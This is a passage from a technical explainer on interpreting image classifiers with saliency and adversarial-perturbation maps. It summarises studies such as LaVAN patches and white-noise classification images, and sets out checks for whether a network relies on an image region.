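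They also replaced 1% to 3% of an image's pixels with noise, choosing either the most sensitive pixels or supposedly insensitive ones, and compared the effect on the network's accuracy. The Fisher maps separated the two groups better than six other explanation methods on brain scans, retinal scans and chest X-rays. Two of these three tasks have only two classes, so a plain gradient of the score difference would have given the same map, but they did not include one in the comparison. The comparison was also uneven because they chose the insensitive pixels differently. For the other methods, they used the lowest-ranked pixels in each map, while for the Fisher method they used the smallest values left after subtracting the sensitive part from the image, so those pixels are probably mostly dark.

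VGG16 and ResNet-18 performed about equally well, but their maps differed. On X-rays of enlarged hearts, VGG16's most sensitive pixels were near the edge of the heart, while ResNet-18's were more spread out. Each map was an average over ten training runs, so the difference is unlikely to come from chance in a single run. Sengupta and Anastasio caution that it doesn't show that either network uses better medical evidence.

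A Fisher map describes only inputs very close to the image it was computed for. When retinal scans and X-rays were altered by an FGSM attack, their recomputed maps had almost no correlation with the originals.

### Can an explanation find the pixels that changed?

Nobody knows exactly which pixels determine a network's decision about an ordinary photograph. In *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks*, Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer (2019) therefore created images for which this is partly known. They divided each of 112 of their own photographs into regions by colour and attacked up to ten regions per photograph separately. Each attack changed pixels only inside its region and aimed to make Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, predict "wolf spider". This produced 608 successful examples.

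Göpfert and colleagues then used three explanation methods to find the attacked region: a plain saliency map, LIME, and guided backpropagation, which drops negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network. They scored the overlap between each explanation and the attacked region with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of pixels the two share by the number in at least one of them. If an explanation and an attacked region have 100 pixels each and share 50, the index is 50/150, or 0.33.

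All three methods did clearly better than random selection. Their average ranks on this index, from 1 (best) to 3 (worst), were 1.36 for LIME, 2.06 for guided backpropagation and 2.58 for the saliency map. LIME probably had an advantage because it selects whole image segments and the attacked regions were also segments, though drawn by a different algorithm.

Although the attack followed the gradient, the saliency map's poor result isn't very surprising. The map uses the gradient at the finished adversarial image, so it shows where a further change would have the most effect, which need not be where the attack made its changes. The altered pixels are also an imperfect answer key, because unaltered pixels can support the new class.

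In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, Borji and Lin (2019) used a method from vision research that needs no gradient. They fed a network images of pure noise, sorted them by predicted class, and averaged each group. The averages, called classification images, show which patterns in the noise pushed the network towards each class.

For a two-class linear model, this recovers the weights. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the average of the images assigned to the positive class approaches 0.8σ · w/‖w‖, where w is the list of weights. With 784 equally strong weights, the pattern's strength is about 0.029σ per pixel. Averaging 10,000 images leaves random noise of 0.01σ, about a third as strong as the pattern.

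Borji and Lin used a million noise images to obtain recognisable shapes for most digits from a convolutional network trained on MNIST, but this did not work for the classes of CIFAR-10. A map's appearance did not reliably indicate how much information it contained. When they classified test digits by matching them to the maps, accuracy was 25.8% with the convolutional network's digit-like maps and 47.6% with the shapeless maps of a simple linear classifier.

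They also planted a small patch in MNIST and CIFAR-10 training images, and report that classification images can detect such patch attacks. A planted patch is a better known answer to check the method against than pixels altered after training, because the network could learn the patch as a normal cue.

Testing with noise images can still miss a patch if the images almost never contain anything like it. Suppose a network responds only when all nine pixels of a 3 by 3 patch are brighter than 0.9. With noise spread evenly between 0 and 1, this happens about once in a billion images, so a million images would probably not reveal the patch.

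### A patch in the corner

An attack can also work in a part of the image that normally provides little information about the class. In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) replaced a 42-by-42-pixel square, about 2% of the image, near the corner of a photograph and left the main object uncovered. They optimised the square to make Inception v3 predict a chosen wrong class.

When the patch could have values beyond black and white, it produced the target class with at least 90% confidence in more than three quarters of the attempts. Moving one of these patches by a single pixel restored the original class.

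Karmon and colleagues then optimised patches over many photographs and positions. When the patches used normal pixel values and stayed in the bottom right corner, they made the target class the top prediction in 74.1% of attempts on 100 new photographs. The classifier gave the target class at least 90% confidence in 28.3% of attempts.

Such a patch can work even if ordinary photographs contain no strong evidence in the corner, so its success doesn't mean that the classifier normally decides from there. Average pooling may be one reason a small patch can override the object. In the earlier example, the correct class led by 2 points in each of 49 cells, or 98 points in total. A patch that affects only four cells can reverse the decision by giving the wrong class 25 extra points in each, or 100 in total.

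Karmon and colleagues also tried to undo the attack by following the gradient back to the original class, allowing every pixel to change. In some examples, the largest changes were outside the patch, and in others the correction left the patch mostly unchanged. A map of the easiest correction can therefore miss the cause of an error, because there may be many other ways to change the network's decision.

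### Checking the location in a new map

Suppose an L2 perturbation map of a 60 by 60 pixel drawing has half its energy in a 10 by 10 pixel patch around a crossing, far more than if the energy were spread evenly. Several checks can help establish whether the network depends on that patch.

The easiest check is to vary the attack norm. A one-step L∞ attack doesn't help, because it changes nearly every pixel by the same amount. If L2 and sparse attacks both concentrate on the patch, its importance doesn't depend on one norm. If only a group-sparse attack concentrates there, the network may be sensitive to the patch's combined gradient, but the compact shape probably comes from the group-sparsity penalty. If a sparse attack changes single pixels elsewhere, those pixels may be individually more influential than any in the patch.

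The next check is to repeat the attack from perhaps 20 random starting points. The resulting perturbations may be nearly at right angles to one another, so averaging their signed values could cancel a real effect. A better comparison is the share of each perturbation's energy that falls in the patch. If that share stays near 50%, it suggests the location is stable. If it varies between 5% and 80%, the original map showed only one of many routes across the boundary.

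Retraining the network with different random seeds tests whether the location is specific to one network. If it reappears each time, the data, architecture or training method probably favours it. If it moves, the map may still be correct for the first network, but it is not evidence about the task in general. The maps should be compared individually, because an average can show a pattern that no single network has.

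Another control is to make the same map for an untrained copy of the network. If that map highlights the same patch, the pattern may come from the image's contrast, the network's layers or the attack rather than from training. Elliott and colleagues did this gradually, replacing trained weights with random ones layer by layer, starting at the output. The highlighted areas spread from the objects to other objects and textures, then mostly disappeared. The maps therefore depended on what the network had learned, though this does not prove that the highlighted locations were correct.

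A more direct test is to run two new attacks, one restricted to the patch and one to the rest of the image, with the same L2 limit:

| Attack inside the patch | Attack on the rest | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Fails | The network is especially sensitive in the patch |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The network is also vulnerable elsewhere |
| Fails | Succeeds | The map overstated the patch's importance |
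| Fails | Fails | The attack needs both areas, the limit is too small, or the search failed |

The two attacks may differ less than the map suggests. With half the gradient's energy in each area, either attack can raise the loss by about 71% as much as an unrestricted one. Measuring the smallest successful perturbation in each area gives a finer comparison than checking whether each attack succeeds at one limit. An equal L∞ limit would favor the attack on the rest of the image, which has 35 times as many pixels.

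The two areas also differ in size, so the attack should be repeated in other 10 by 10 patches, including some in empty corners. If those patches work just as well, the crossing is not special. If the crossing works best, the network is unusually sensitive there, but LaVAN shows why this doesn't establish what the network normally uses.

To test whether a classifier normally relies on a region, researchers need to change the region's content in ordinary ways. If the image is a computer-drawn curve, the program can redraw the strands so that they no longer cross. In a photograph, researchers can replace the region in several ways, such as with a blur, a plain colour and generated background. If every replacement changes the prediction, the prediction probably depends on the region. If only one kind does, the replacement itself may be responsible, as in the spider photograph. If a tiny optimised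 attack changes the prediction but ordinary replacements don't, the region is probably vulnerable to attack but not normally used as evidence.

Finally, an attack may miss part of the boundary where gradients are weak. Woods and colleagues point out that in a ReLU network, zero gradient at every training image doesn't guarantee a safe distance around any of them. Attacking the difference between class scores and starting from random points both help, for the reasons given earlier. Researchers should also raise the limit on the perturbation's size until the attack could replace the whole image with one from another class. If the attack still fails, the search is at fault, because a successful change exists within the limit.

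Researchers can also check a flat area without gradients by changing the brightness of a suspected region in small steps and recording the difference between the two highest class scores. If this margin stays steady and then suddenly drops, the region can affect the decision even though the gradient did not show this. If the margin hardly changes over the full brightness range, brightness alone has little influence there, but a different pattern in the same region could still matter.
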